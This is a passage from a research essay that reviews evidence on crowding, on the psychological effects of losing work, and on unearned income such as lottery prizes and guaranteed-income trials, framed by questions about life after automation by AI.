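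*The Experience of Crowding in Primary and Secondary Environments* (Stokols, 1976) reviews experiments that changed how crowded people felt without changing the amount of space. In one, people put as many miniature figures as they could into a model room without making it crowded, and they fitted in more when the room had partitions. In another, people playing a game in a small space felt more crowded when they competed than when they cooperated. A competitor has to watch the other players, which makes their closeness harder to ignore.

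The results with partitions would not have surprised Calhoun. *The urban animal* (Ramsden, 2009) argues that researchers who shifted their focus from density to unwanted contact had moved closer to Calhoun's own view. Late in life, Calhoun was dismayed that people remembered his work for the simple message that density causes pathology.

Cohen and Sherrod argue that partitions, rules and cooperation help because they give people control. People nearby can get in one's way and, if they are strangers, may do something unexpected. On this view, density harms people when they think they can't do anything about it.

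In an elevator experiment, Judith Rodin and her colleagues had assistants stand so that an unsuspecting rider was either next to the buttons or on the other side of the car. Riders who could reach the buttons felt less crowded and thought the elevator was larger. Everyone was in the same car with the same number of people, so density can't explain the difference.

In a 1974 experiment, Sherrod put people in a crowded room and told some of them that they could leave whenever they liked. Those people later tolerated frustration better than the people who weren't told this. Psychologists had already found that being able to stop a loud noise helped people in a similar way, even if they never stopped it.

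Some of the evidence that a sense of control helps people cope with crowding is less convincing. Ellen Langer and Susan Saegert told some shoppers in New York supermarkets how people typically react to crowds. These shoppers did their tasks more efficiently and enjoyed themselves more, which Cohen and Sherrod count as a benefit of control. But the information helped just as clearly when the store was not crowded, so it may simply have put people at ease. In *The perception of crowding*, giving people a sense of control made them feel less crowded only under limited conditions.

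Crowding may also do more harm to people who are already worried. Walden and Forsyth (1981), in *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind*, found that people who were both crowded and expecting something stressful reported more stress and showed physical signs of anxiety. They concluded that the two sources of stress interact, so their combined effect can't be predicted by adding their separate effects. This fits Booth's finding that crowded homes did the most harm to families with other problems.

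Cohen and Sherrod go further and claim that crowded homes mainly harm people who already have little control over their lives: the very young, the old, the poor and people in institutions. The household studies roughly fit this claim. But these groups also tend to be less healthy and to spend more hours at home or in one building. Either difference could make crowding worse for them, even if feelings of control have no effect. The household studies did not measure control, as Cohen and Sherrod acknowledge.

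Their best direct evidence is Rodin's study of children from crowded and uncrowded apartments. The children from crowded apartments were less likely to choose for themselves when Rodin let them, and an unsolvable puzzle hurt their later performance more. They behaved as though they had learned that their actions made little difference, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Similarly, the yoked monkeys in the previous section were less bold than monkeys that had controlled their rewards. But Rodin could not assign families to apartments, so something else about the crowded homes may have been responsible.

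### Hong Kong and the Kalahari

Density alone does not seem to break down human society. Hong Kong was very crowded in the 1960s, but when Robert Mitchell interviewed a large sample of residents, he found that the number of rooms in a home had no bearing on emotional stability. Families with little floor space per person showed some superficial signs of stress, but only if their incomes were low.

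Mitchell found the clearest signs of strain where unrelated families shared a home on an upper floor. These families could not choose their housemates and had to go down many flights of stairs to get away from them. The strain seems to have come from a lack of control, though families who could afford to live elsewhere had presumably done so.

The !Kung, hunter-gatherers on the edge of the Kalahari Desert, are at the other extreme. They have a vast area to live in but build their huts close together and sit almost touching. In *Crowding among Hunter-Gatherers*, Draper (1973) reports that they seem to be crowded by choice and lack the biological signs of stress. She concludes that crowded living does not by itself cause harmful stress.

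The !Kung are good evidence against a fixed human need for space, but weaker evidence that crowding is harmless. Their diet and constant walking might keep their blood pressure low even if crowding were stressful, and the city dwellers Draper compared them with also differed in many other ways. Most importantly, a !Kung family that had quarreled with its neighbors could join another camp, while Calhoun's mice and the poorer families in Hong Kong had nowhere else to go.

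### Dormitories and prisons

The psychologist Andrew Baum thought Freedman's experiments were too brief to compare with Calhoun's, so he studied college dormitories, where students had to live with crowding for months. As Ramsden recounts, Baum and his collaborators compared dormitories in which rooms opened onto a long corridor with dormitories that grouped rooms into suites. Students had about the same amount of space in both, but those on corridors kept running into many people they had not chosen to meet.

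Students on corridors felt more crowded and tried to avoid other people. They withdrew more often in a laboratory game in which two players can cooperate, compete or withdraw. They were less likely to ask questions when put in an ambiguous situation. They also said that trying to improve things was not worth the effort.

This is probably the closest human parallel to the withdrawn mice, and it appeared without any increase in density. But the parallel is limited, since the students did not attack one another and were still attending classes. Cohen and Sherrod note that the students seemed helpless only when they did not expect to deal with another person. When they expected an interaction, they took active steps to avoid it. Avoiding people you keep bumping into may be a sensible response, whereas the beautiful ones in Universe 25 could not court even when they had the chance.

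When three students shared a room built for two, women reported more health problems than women with one roommate. Men with two roommates did not report more health problems or visit the health center more often than other men, but they were less satisfied with their roommates.

Prisons are a harsher test because nobody can leave. David D'Atri found that prisoners who slept in dormitories had higher blood pressure than prisoners in single cells. In *Crowding in a Woman's Prison*, Ruback and Carr (1984) studied the records of 561 women and found that disciplinary infractions were related to the prison's average population, even after controlling for other factors. In a separate survey, women who felt they had more control reported less stress and fewer physical symptoms.

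These findings have other possible explanations. Wardens don't assign prisoners to cells at random, and a full prison may have too few guards, too few jobs and longer waits. A prisoner who feels ill may also feel less in control, so the illness could come first. Still, in both the prison and dormitory studies, people did badly when they couldn't get away from one another. Giving prisoners single cells would reduce unwanted contact even if the prison held as many people as before.

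### How other primates cope

Mice are distant relatives of people, so monkeys and apes may be a better guide. In *Coping with Crowding* (2000), Frans de Waal, Filippo Aureli and Peter Judge argue that primates adjust to density in ways that rodents apparently do not. De Waal had earlier studied chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. The chimpanzees spent the summer on an outdoor island and the winter in a hall about one-twentieth the size. They were somewhat more aggressive in winter, but they also groomed one another more and made more of the submissive greetings that ease tension.

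De Waal and his colleagues also compared rhesus monkeys living at very different densities, from an island where they roamed freely to small pens. Aggression increased far less with density than the rodent studies would suggest, even though rhesus monkeys have a reputation for fighting. Crowded monkeys also spent more time grooming. Chimpanzees confined for short periods instead became quieter and interacted less, much as people do in an elevator.

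These primates felt the crowding, since their extra grooming and silence would make little sense otherwise. But they had ways of preventing fights, and people have more. This is the kind of difference Steel's method is meant to find, because it occurs in the middle of Calhoun's causal chain. If crowded primates can keep contact from turning into violence, the attacks on mothers and litters need not follow.

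The primate groups differed from Universe 25 in more than species. Zookeepers control breeding, so the chimpanzees never had to deal with hundreds of young rivals. Nobody has let a monkey colony grow until it had more animals than social roles, and doing so would be cruel.

### Following people over time

More recent researchers have used better methods to separate crowding from poverty, such as following the same people as their circumstances change. In *Dynamic Role of Social Support in the Link Between Chronic Stress and Psychological Distress*, Lepore, Evans and Schneider (1991) tracked college students who shared apartments. After two months, students with supportive housemates coped better with crowding. After eight months, this benefit had disappeared because students in crowded apartments no longer felt as well supported. They seem to have withdrawn from the people who might have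 helped them.

That result casts further doubt on Freedman's short experiments, because a researcher who stopped after two months would have concluded that friendly housemates solved the problem. It also supports Baum's view that people withdraw from contact when crowding is prolonged.

Another method is to study crowding that arises partly by chance. In *The effect of overcrowded housing on children's performance at school*, the economists Goux and Maurin (2005) used the sex of French children's siblings. Parents are more willing to put two boys or two girls in one bedroom than a boy and a girl, so families of the same size and income can end up in differently crowded homes by chance. Goux and Maurin concluded that crowding made children more likely to be held back a year at school. Having a brother instead of a sister might affect schoolwork in other ways, but this method separates the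 effects of crowding from those of poverty much better than the district studies could. The result is also consistent with Booth's conclusion that children bear much of the harm.

Rotella and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Population Densities Predict Decreasing Fertility Rates over Time*, examined 174 countries from 1950 to 2019. Contrary to Calhoun's prediction, birth rates tended to fall as countries became denser, even after the researchers accounted for differences in wealth and the position of women.

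Falling birth rates in densely populated countries probably don't mean that people are responding to crowding as the mice did. A country's density is a poor measure of how many people share a room, and birth rates have also fallen in sparsely populated countries such as Finland. People can plan to have fewer children because housing is expensive or because they want to spend more on each child, whereas the last female mice, as far as anyone could tell, made no such plans.

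*Fertility Differences by Housing Type* (Kulu and Vikat, 2007) used Finnish records to follow couples as they moved. Couples in single-family houses had more children than couples in apartments, and births rose soon after a move. Much of the difference came from couples who moved because they wanted a child, though living in a spacious house for a long time also seemed to encourage a third child. Calhoun's mice still did not breed when Marsden moved them to roomier pens, whereas the Finnish couples had put off having children without losing the ability to form a family.

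Some earlier evidence suggests that small homes reduce births. *Crowding and Human Reproduction*, a paper from the 1970s, describes previous research on the subject as cursory, but cites a study in Colombia in which families in apartments had fewer children than families in houses they could extend. A family that can add a room has less reason to stop at two children, so a breakdown of behavior isn't needed to explain the difference.

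Crowded homes can therefore harm children, strain friendships and lead some couples to have fewer children. People also suffer when they can't control whom they meet, especially in institutions. These are good reasons to build larger homes and give prisoners their own cells. But no human study has found a social collapse like the one in Universe 25, even in Hong Kong, which was crowded for decades.

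### More people than jobs to do

Calhoun gave more weight to a shortage of social roles than to crowding, but nearly all of the human research is about crowding. The exception is a branch of psychology that studies how many roles are available rather than how much space people have. Roger Barker and his colleagues observed that every setting needs a certain number of people to run it. A school play may need 20 actors whether the school has 60 pupils or 2,000. Stokols reports Barker's finding that students in small schools got their satisfaction from being competent and taking on challenges, while students in large schools more often got it from watching others.

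Allan Wicker tested this idea in experiments that Stokols describes. He and a colleague had small groups run a slot-car task, a game with toy racing cars. Some groups had three people for a job that needed two, while others had exactly as many people as the job needed, either two or three. People in the overstaffed groups felt less needed, less important and less valuable. Groups of three felt this way only when the job needed two, so the shortage of roles caused the feeling, not the size of the group.

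Wicker then kept the group at four and changed the number of jobs. When there were too few jobs, people again felt less important. They also felt less influential in decisions and found the situation less pleasant, but they did not feel more crowded. The people who felt most crowded were in groups with too *many* jobs, probably because they had to keep moving around one another to get everything done.

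Wicker's experiment with toy cars separated two of the conditions that Universe 25 combined. People felt unimportant when they had no role and crowded when they were busy in a small space. An uncrowded society could therefore have the problem that worried Calhoun most, and researchers studying housing density would never detect it.

Wicker's experiments were very different from life after automation. The spare player in a slot-car game loses nothing important and afterward goes back to being a student, a friend or a daughter. The experiments also did not vary whether people had plenty to live on. They suggest that people notice quickly when a group doesn't need them, but they don't show whether the feeling would last for years, or whether someone with a comfortable income and no job would find other people who did need them.

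## Do people lose their sense of purpose when they lose work?

The spare players in Wicker's experiments had nothing to do for the length of a game. In Marienthal, an Austrian village with one large employer, most residents lost their jobs when the textile factory closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village, and their 1933 account still shapes research on unemployment.

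Researchers have since found that losing a job usually causes distress, and that lost income is probably only part of the reason. They have measured purpose much less often. Unemployed people feel less useful to others than employed people do, but some low-paid workers report more purpose after they retire.

The people of Marienthal lost their role and their income at the same time. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes the village as a place of absolute poverty, where people could not afford necessities such as food or clothing. The 1933 study called the villagers' free time a "tragic gift" because they squandered it and felt worse for doing so. But hunger also makes people listless, so the loss of their role may not fully explain how they used their time.

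*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from Marienthal who longed to go back to the factory, only partly for the pay. Alone at home all day, she said, "one isn't really alive." Nobody in Marienthal had lost the work and kept the wages, so the researchers there could not check whether she would have felt the same if she had still had the income. Musk's forecast differs from Marienthal's experience because it combines the loss of work with plenty rather than scarcity.

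Most other research from the period has the same limitation. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of more than 100 Depression-era studies. The review concluded that unemployment took away people's purpose, confidence and sense of time, and left them apathetic rather than politically radical. Most of those people had presumably lost their income as well.

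### What a job supplies besides pay

Jahoda later turned her observations into a theory. People take jobs for the pay, which she called the manifest function of work. She argued that work also has latent benefits, which neither the worker nor the employer intends: time structure, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity, and shared goals that make workers feel useful to others.

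Jahoda called this last benefit "collective purpose." Of the five, it is the closest to purpose in the ordinary sense of having aims worth pursuing, but a person can have one without the other. For example, a hermit who prays all day has an aim but may not feel useful to anybody.

Jahoda thought that practically any job supplies these benefits and that nothing else, including hobbies and volunteering, supplies enough of them to fully replace employment. In a passage that appears in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, she wrote that unemployed people do not enjoy their "leisure" and become disheartened.

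If she was right, people would miss their jobs even in a society without poverty. But part of her argument was that people cannot organize their own time because schools and employers have always done it for them. Children who grew up without a timetable might therefore manage better than their parents, in which case the first generation after automation would struggle most.

The psychologist David Fryer instead blamed the harm of unemployment on losing control over one's life, as Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues explain in *A shorter working week for everyone*. People who don't know whether they can pay next month's rent cannot plan much, however well they fill their days. If Fryer was right, a secure income might undo much of the harm, whereas most of it would remain if Jahoda was right.

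### How much harm does losing a job do?

The largest body of evidence concerns distress. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by 0.51 standard deviations, which means the average unemployed person was more distressed than roughly 70 percent of employed people. About 34 percent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of the employed.

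Paul and Moser concluded from natural experiments and studies that followed people over time that unemployment causes distress. They found that distress also leads to unemployment, since depressed people are more likely to lose a job and less likely to find one, but this effect is weak. Men and blue-collar workers suffered more from unemployment than women and white-collar workers.

This is good evidence that unemployment is harmful, but unemployment takes away a person's pay and role together. Paul and Moser looked at symptoms such as depression and anxiety, and at well-being and self-esteem, but not at purpose.

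They did find two clues about the cause. Unemployment did more harm in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, which suggests that money matters. Programs to help people who stayed unemployed reduced their distress by 0.35 standard deviations. Although the figures come from different studies, that is a good part of the 0.51 gap, which suggests that some of the harm can be repaired without a job.

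An earlier review of 104 studies, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), casts some doubt on the first clue because it found that the amount of unemployment benefit made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. The two results may be compatible, since protection can include more than the size of the payment, and countries with weak protection differ from the others in many ways.

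Paul and colleagues came closer to measuring purpose. They combined 106 studies, in many of which researchers asked people directly about Jahoda's five benefits. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people scored below employed people, in standard deviations. The last column shows how strongly each item predicted mental health after controlling for the others.

| What people reported having | Shortfall among the unemployed | Shortfall among the retired | Strength as a predictor of mental health |
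|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Enough money | 0.73 | No clear shortfall | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear shortfall | 0.15 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Unemployed people have less collective purpose than employed people, but the gap in status is much larger. Money was the strongest predictor of mental health, and collective purpose came second. Jahoda had hoped that the modern welfare state would protect people from the worst effects of poverty, and Paul and colleagues think she underestimated how much it hurts to be merely poorer than others.

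These are correlations, and causation may run in both directions, since depression can make people feel useless. All six items together explained only 19 percent of the variation in mental health. Most of the studies came from Australia, North America and western Europe.

Homemakers are a problem for Jahoda's theory. They did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the six items, and they reported more collective purpose than unemployed people. Paul and colleagues suggest that many homemakers are on parental leave and so still benefit from the job they will return to. They similarly suggest that the shortfall among students is small because education resembles work and prepares people for it.

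That may be true of some of them, but a simpler explanation is that a parent at home with two small children has a role, with recognized tasks and people who depend on her, even though nobody employs her. If every contented person without a job counts as indirectly employed, no evidence could count against the claim that employment is essential. The comparison with homemakers rests on few studies, however, so a moderate difference may have gone undetected.

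### Work or cash in a refugee camp

To separate the role from the income, an experimenter has to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam and colleagues did this from late 2019 in Bangladesh's camps for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal jobs, and only 11 percent of those in the study had worked in the previous month.

The researchers recruited 745 adults and randomly assigned their neighborhood blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 of their neighbors were doing. They worked about three days a week, two and a half hours a day, and earned an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. The cash group got 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group got 50 taka for answering the same survey.

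Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures into one index: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Work raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. People in the work group were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

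Life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups. Had the researchers asked about nothing else, they might have concluded that money was enough.

Self-worth was the closest of the seven measures to purpose, though none measured purpose itself. People ranked themselves against the person who brought the most value to their family, and then against the person who brought the most to their community. Men ranked themselves higher within the family when they had work, and lower when they received cash without work. Women's ranking rose in both groups. The men were traditionally the breadwinners, so a payment without work may have reminded them of the role they had lost.

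The evidence for other items on Jahoda's list was weaker. The researchers gave some workers a calendar of their working days to add structure, but it made no difference. Workers had slightly more conversations than people in the cash group, but not on the days they worked. Those who had been most idle before the study gained no more than the rest. Most of these checks were not separate experiments, and a calendar is a weak substitute for a routine, so time structure and company may still matter. But the results point mainly to status, specifically status at home.

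After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers, who were very poor, one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it for no pay. About 55 percent were willing to do it even if they had to give up a 200 taka payment for answering a short survey, an amount roughly equal to the average participant's savings. In the published abstract, Hussam and colleagues report a higher share willing to forgo cash, 66 percent.

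Most of the workers then lost the job for good. Six weeks later they still reported less stress and better well-being than the control group. The researchers detected no harm from losing the job, perhaps because everybody knew from the start that it would end.

The trial is the best evidence that a job can benefit people in ways that the same amount of money cannot. But the refugees were far from well off. They also had little else to do, and money could not change that. On average, they spent about eight waking hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle. A two-hour clerical task might add much less for someone with a good income in a rich country, who could join a choir, take a course or coach a football team.

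### Jobs for Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, the public employment service of Lower Austria introduced a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, it offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months, and residents were free to decline. Some took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but more joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, renovated furniture or maintained public gardens.

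Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start work four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the first group had started. Unlike Hussam and colleagues, they asked about each of Jahoda's benefits.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the early starters scored 0.68 for the overall benefits of work, including money, and the others scored 0.57. The early starters had less financial strain, had more social recognition and reported higher well-being. They also scored higher on collective purpose, at 0.62 compared with 0.55, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss of collective purpose to a gain of nearly a fifth of the scale. It is therefore unclear from this trial whether a guaranteed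 job restores purpose.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the income. The early starters earned an average of 1,280 euros a month, 392 more than the people who were still waiting, and the extra money alone might have made them feel better.

The people who were waiting for a job had just begun their training when they answered the survey, and were about two months from starting work. Their income was almost the same as that of long-term unemployed people in similar towns without the program, but they rated their social status higher, at 0.61 against 0.50. Knowing that a job was coming seems to have raised their view of their own standing before they had done any of the work or received any of the pay. The training may also have helped, and the comparison is rough because only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey.

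The benefits did not wear off quickly. A year later, participants still scored higher than people in the other towns, by 0.65 to 0.52.

### One day a week

The Rohingya workers felt better with about seven and a half hours of work a week. Kamerāde and colleagues found a similar figure for Britain, using a survey of almost 85,000 people from 2009 to 2018. They compared the same people in and out of work, so lasting differences such as temperament could not explain the results. They also adjusted for household income and for how much a person's health limited their work.

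The survey measured distress with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. When unemployed people took a job of eight hours a week or less, men's scores improved by 1.1 points and women's by 0.9. For most groups, longer hours made little further difference. The University of Cambridge, where several of the researchers worked, described the "effective dose" of work as about one day a week.

The pattern has exceptions. For men who had been neither working nor looking for work, often because of illness or caring duties, distress did not fall significantly until they worked more than 32 hours. Yet life satisfaction rose with a job of a few hours, both for these men and for unemployed men. The gain then faded or disappeared at 16 to 24 hours and came back at longer hours. It seems unlikely that 20 hours of work would satisfy people less than eight, so the results may partly reflect differences between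 the people who take each kind of job.

Someone recovering from depression may take a small job because she already feels better, and comparing her with her earlier self does not rule this out. The survey also did not measure purpose, so the one-day figure applies only to distress and, less reliably, to satisfaction.

If the figure is right, people could share out a much smaller amount of work and keep most of its mental health benefits. It also raises a question about Jahoda's theory, because eight hours of work leaves most of the week without structure, activity or colleagues. People may benefit from such a small job because it lets them name an occupation when someone asks what they do.

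### Retiring from unemployment

Retirement offers a way to test this, because an unemployed person who retires changes status without starting to do anything new. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used a German survey that questions the same people year after year, and found that unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the increase was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about twice what newlyweds gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) reported that people who retired from a job were on average as satisfied as before.

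The three economists explain this with a social norm. Germans expect healthy adults of working age to have a job, but they don't expect it of pensioners. An unemployed person who retires therefore no longer falls short of the norm, even if their daily life stays the same.

Two further results support Hetschko and colleagues. The gain was larger when retirement was outside the person's control, so it doesn't seem to come from contented people choosing to retire. It was also larger for men, as they would expect if the norm weighs more heavily on men. In a column for VoxEU, they add that retirement brought satisfaction back to its level before the last spell of unemployment. They conclude that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

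That conclusion may go too far, because retirement brings a pension and an end to job applications and rejections, as well as a new label. The results held up when the economists allowed for other changes in people's lives, but relief at no longer having to hope for a job is hard to measure.

The figures from Paul and colleagues fit both explanations. Retired people had much more status and far fewer money worries than unemployed people, but slightly less social contact. A busier social life therefore doesn't explain why retirement is easier than unemployment.

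All of this concerns life satisfaction. In *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021), however, the same economists report that unemployment leaves people's feelings from moment to moment mostly unchanged. An unemployed woman may enjoy her afternoon as much as before and still think her life is going badly.

Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) found that lower-income workers gain a sense of meaning and purpose when they retire, a result the economist Betsey Stevenson cites in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. This is hard to reconcile with Jahoda's view that practically any job lets people feel part of something worthwhile. Some jobs may take up the time and energy that people need for what they care about.

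The finding is also compatible with the table above, in which retired people have less collective purpose than employed people, because that figure covers retired people at all income levels and measures how useful they feel to others. A former warehouse worker who now spends her days painting might score lower on usefulness but higher on purpose.

### When few people work

Retired people are comfortable without jobs partly because everyone agrees that they have done their share. If machines did nearly all the work, that excuse might apply to everyone. Unemployed people lag furthest behind employed people in status, and a person loses little status by not having a job when hardly anyone has one.

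People might also find company more easily if few of them worked, because their friends would be free at the same times. An unemployed person today is free on a Tuesday morning, when most of his friends are at work. Stevenson points out that people benefit from having time off together, in the evenings and at weekends, and not just from how much time off they have.

Purpose may not recover so easily. A person who feels useless because nobody needs her help gains nothing from learning that her neighbor isn't needed either. In Wicker's experiments, a spare player felt less important because the group could manage without him, and adding a second spare player would probably not have helped.

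In two of the cases above, few people in the community worked. Most workers in Marienthal lost their jobs at once, and the villagers still suffered. Work also helped people in the Rohingya camps, even though hardly anyone there had a job. Sharing the loss evidently doesn't remove all of the harm. But both communities were very poor, and both got their ideas about work from a society where men were supposed to earn a living. A job in the camps may also have raised a man's status because so few others had one.

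Stevenson describes a case without such poverty. In the 20th century, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food took over much of the work of American housewives. Millions of women went through this change in the same decades, so none of them was singled out. At first it saved less time than one might expect, because standards of cleanliness and cooking rose too. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers now do combined.

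By then many women felt that this work no longer had much point. In 1963 Betty Friedan called their unhappiness "the problem that has no name." She wanted women to keep the machines and find other sources of purpose in education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs. The share of American women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century.

This suggests that people can lose purpose when machines take over their tasks, even if everyone around them is in the same position. It is weaker evidence than the trials because Friedan described a mood without measuring it. The women also had a particular grievance, because law and custom kept many of them out of other roles. Paid work did not simply solve the problem, either. Stevenson notes that women's reported well-being fell in the 1970s and 1980s, while their roles were changing fastest.

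The housewives could at least move into work that machines had not taken over. If AI did all paid work too, people would need roles that don't depend on an employer, such as volunteering. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much *ikigai*, or purpose in life, they felt. Stevenson reports that people with higher incomes felt only slightly more of it, while people who volunteered and took part in community life felt much more. Purposeful people may be more likely to volunteer, so this doesn't show that volunteering would give purpose to someone who had lost a job.

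Religion may also affect whether people lose their sense of purpose. In a comparison of 132 countries, people in poorer ones were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how religious each country was. People who find purpose in religion may depend less on employment for it than Jahoda supposed.

Nobody can yet observe a rich society in which few people work, and the first workers AI displaces will not live in one. A translator who loses her job to AI today still sees her neighbors leave for the office every morning. If she feels useless, it may be partly because she compares herself with them. Her experience would therefore be better evidence about the transition than about what comes after it. But the transition could last a long time. Stevenson points out that the typical person born when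 industrialization took off in Britain had stopped working before it brought people like them any gains.

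## What do unearned money and free time do to people?

Unlike the villagers of Marienthal, lottery winners have more money than before and can keep their jobs. If unearned wealth were harmful in itself, it should harm them, but researchers have found little sign of this. Lasting wealth makes people slightly more satisfied with their lives, and most keep working almost as much as before. However, these researchers have hardly ever asked about purpose.

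### Why lottery prizes make a good experiment

Economists study the effects of lottery winnings by comparing players who had the same chance of winning each prize but won different amounts. Comparing winners with the general public would be misleading, because lottery players differ from other people, and those who buy more tickets win more often.

Some winners of Sweden's Triss scratch cards go on a television show, where each draws a new ticket that decides the size of the prize. On average, guests who draw $500,000 differ from those who draw $10,000 only in luck, so researchers can compare them to measure the effect of the money. For Kombi, a Swedish lottery with monthly subscriptions, researchers matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month but did not win a large prize.

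If the big winners in these groups are more satisfied years later, the money is the likely reason. The Triss comparison controls for the thrill of winning, since everyone on the show has won something.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports a 2016 survey of 3,362 of these players, 5 to 22 years after their draws. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries. For every $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, a player would have to win around $420,000 to gain as much satisfaction as unemployed Germans gained by retiring. But the effect showed no sign of wearing off, even among people who had won more than a decade before.

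Happiness and mental health improved by less than half as much as life satisfaction, and those smaller improvements may be due to chance. The gain in life satisfaction seems to come mostly from winners' satisfaction with their finances, since adjusting for that shrank the effect by 73 percent. Winners may also have been a little more satisfied with their spare time, but they were not clearly more satisfied with their friends, relatives or health.

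In 1978 Philip Brickman and his colleagues reported that 22 winners of the Illinois lottery were no happier than people from the same areas who had not won. When Lindqvist and colleagues adjusted this result for the size of the prizes, it was almost identical to their own result for happiness. Brickman might have found a difference if he had asked a few hundred winners about life satisfaction, so his study doesn't prove that people get used to anything, as writers often claim.

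The Swedish survey has two limits as evidence about life after work. The players were about 60 years old on average, and half of them skipped a question about satisfaction with work, probably because they had retired. Very few of the players had become rich enough to live as Musk expects everyone to live. The survey reached 415 people who had won more than $200,000, but only eight of them had won more than $1 million.

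### Do winners stop working?

Most lottery winners keep their jobs. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used Swedish government records on about 200,000 players of working age. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced work by 1.3 hours a week, or 4 percent. The share of people with more than minimal earnings from work fell by about two percentage points. Annual earnings fell by 5.5 percent, an effect that lasted more than ten years.

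The winners were also no more likely than other players to change their employer, occupation or industry, and their income from self-employment fell. These results do not support the hope that financial security will lead to many new businesses and second careers.

A prize of $140,000 is too small to test whether Swedes value their jobs for more than the pay, though some surely do. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about $8,400 a year. Hardly anyone in Sweden could live on that alone, so a winner who stays at work may love the job or may just need the rest of her salary.

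### A thousand dollars a month

Cash grants resemble Musk's "universal high income" more closely than lottery prizes do, because they arrive regularly and recipients don't have to buy a ticket. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) note in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2016 that automation might make a universal income necessary and that someone should test the idea on a smaller scale first. He then helped fund one of the largest American trials, which the research organization OpenResearch studied.

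The trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023 in Texas and Illinois. Two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined. Their households had earned an average of about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the larger grant raised household income by about 40 percent.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that people who got the larger grant worked somewhat less. The share in work fell by 4.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and average working time fell by one to two hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar of the grant, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

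Participants also kept time diaries on a phone app, so the researchers could see what replaced the work. Most of the extra time went to leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more of them started one. Recipients who had jobs did not have better ones than workers in the control group did.

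Recipients were also about four percentage points more likely to report a disability, though this difference had faded by the end. They may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that some people who had stopped working may have come to see themselves as disabled because it reduced the stigma of not having a job. If so, the grant replaced their pay without giving them the socially accepted reason for not working that pensioners have.

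Free money does not seem to have made work look pointless to the people who received it. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that recipients came to see work as *more* important, both for individuals and for society. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unearned income eroded respect for work. Perhaps recipients wanted to distance themselves from the stereotype of people who live on handouts.

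### Why the improvement faded

In the first year of the grant, recipients reported higher life satisfaction and better moods than the control group. The difference shrank and was no longer significant in the second year, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though that may be chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress, which was almost a tenth of a standard deviation lower in the first year. It found no improvement in mental health after that.

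Too few recipients were out of work because of the grant to support the idea that free time harmed their well-being. Their well-being did slip as their work fell further behind the control group's, but the grant left only about four in a hundred out of work. Even if each of them became as distressed as the average unemployed person, who is about half a standard deviation more distressed than people with jobs, the average for all recipients would worsen by only 0.02 standard deviations, about a fifth of the first-year improvement in stress.

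Other explanations are more plausible. The recipients may have become used to the money. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have prevented more worry than usual. And the recipients knew the payments would end. They spent nearly all the money and took on slightly more debt, so the last year may have brought new worries about paying the rent.

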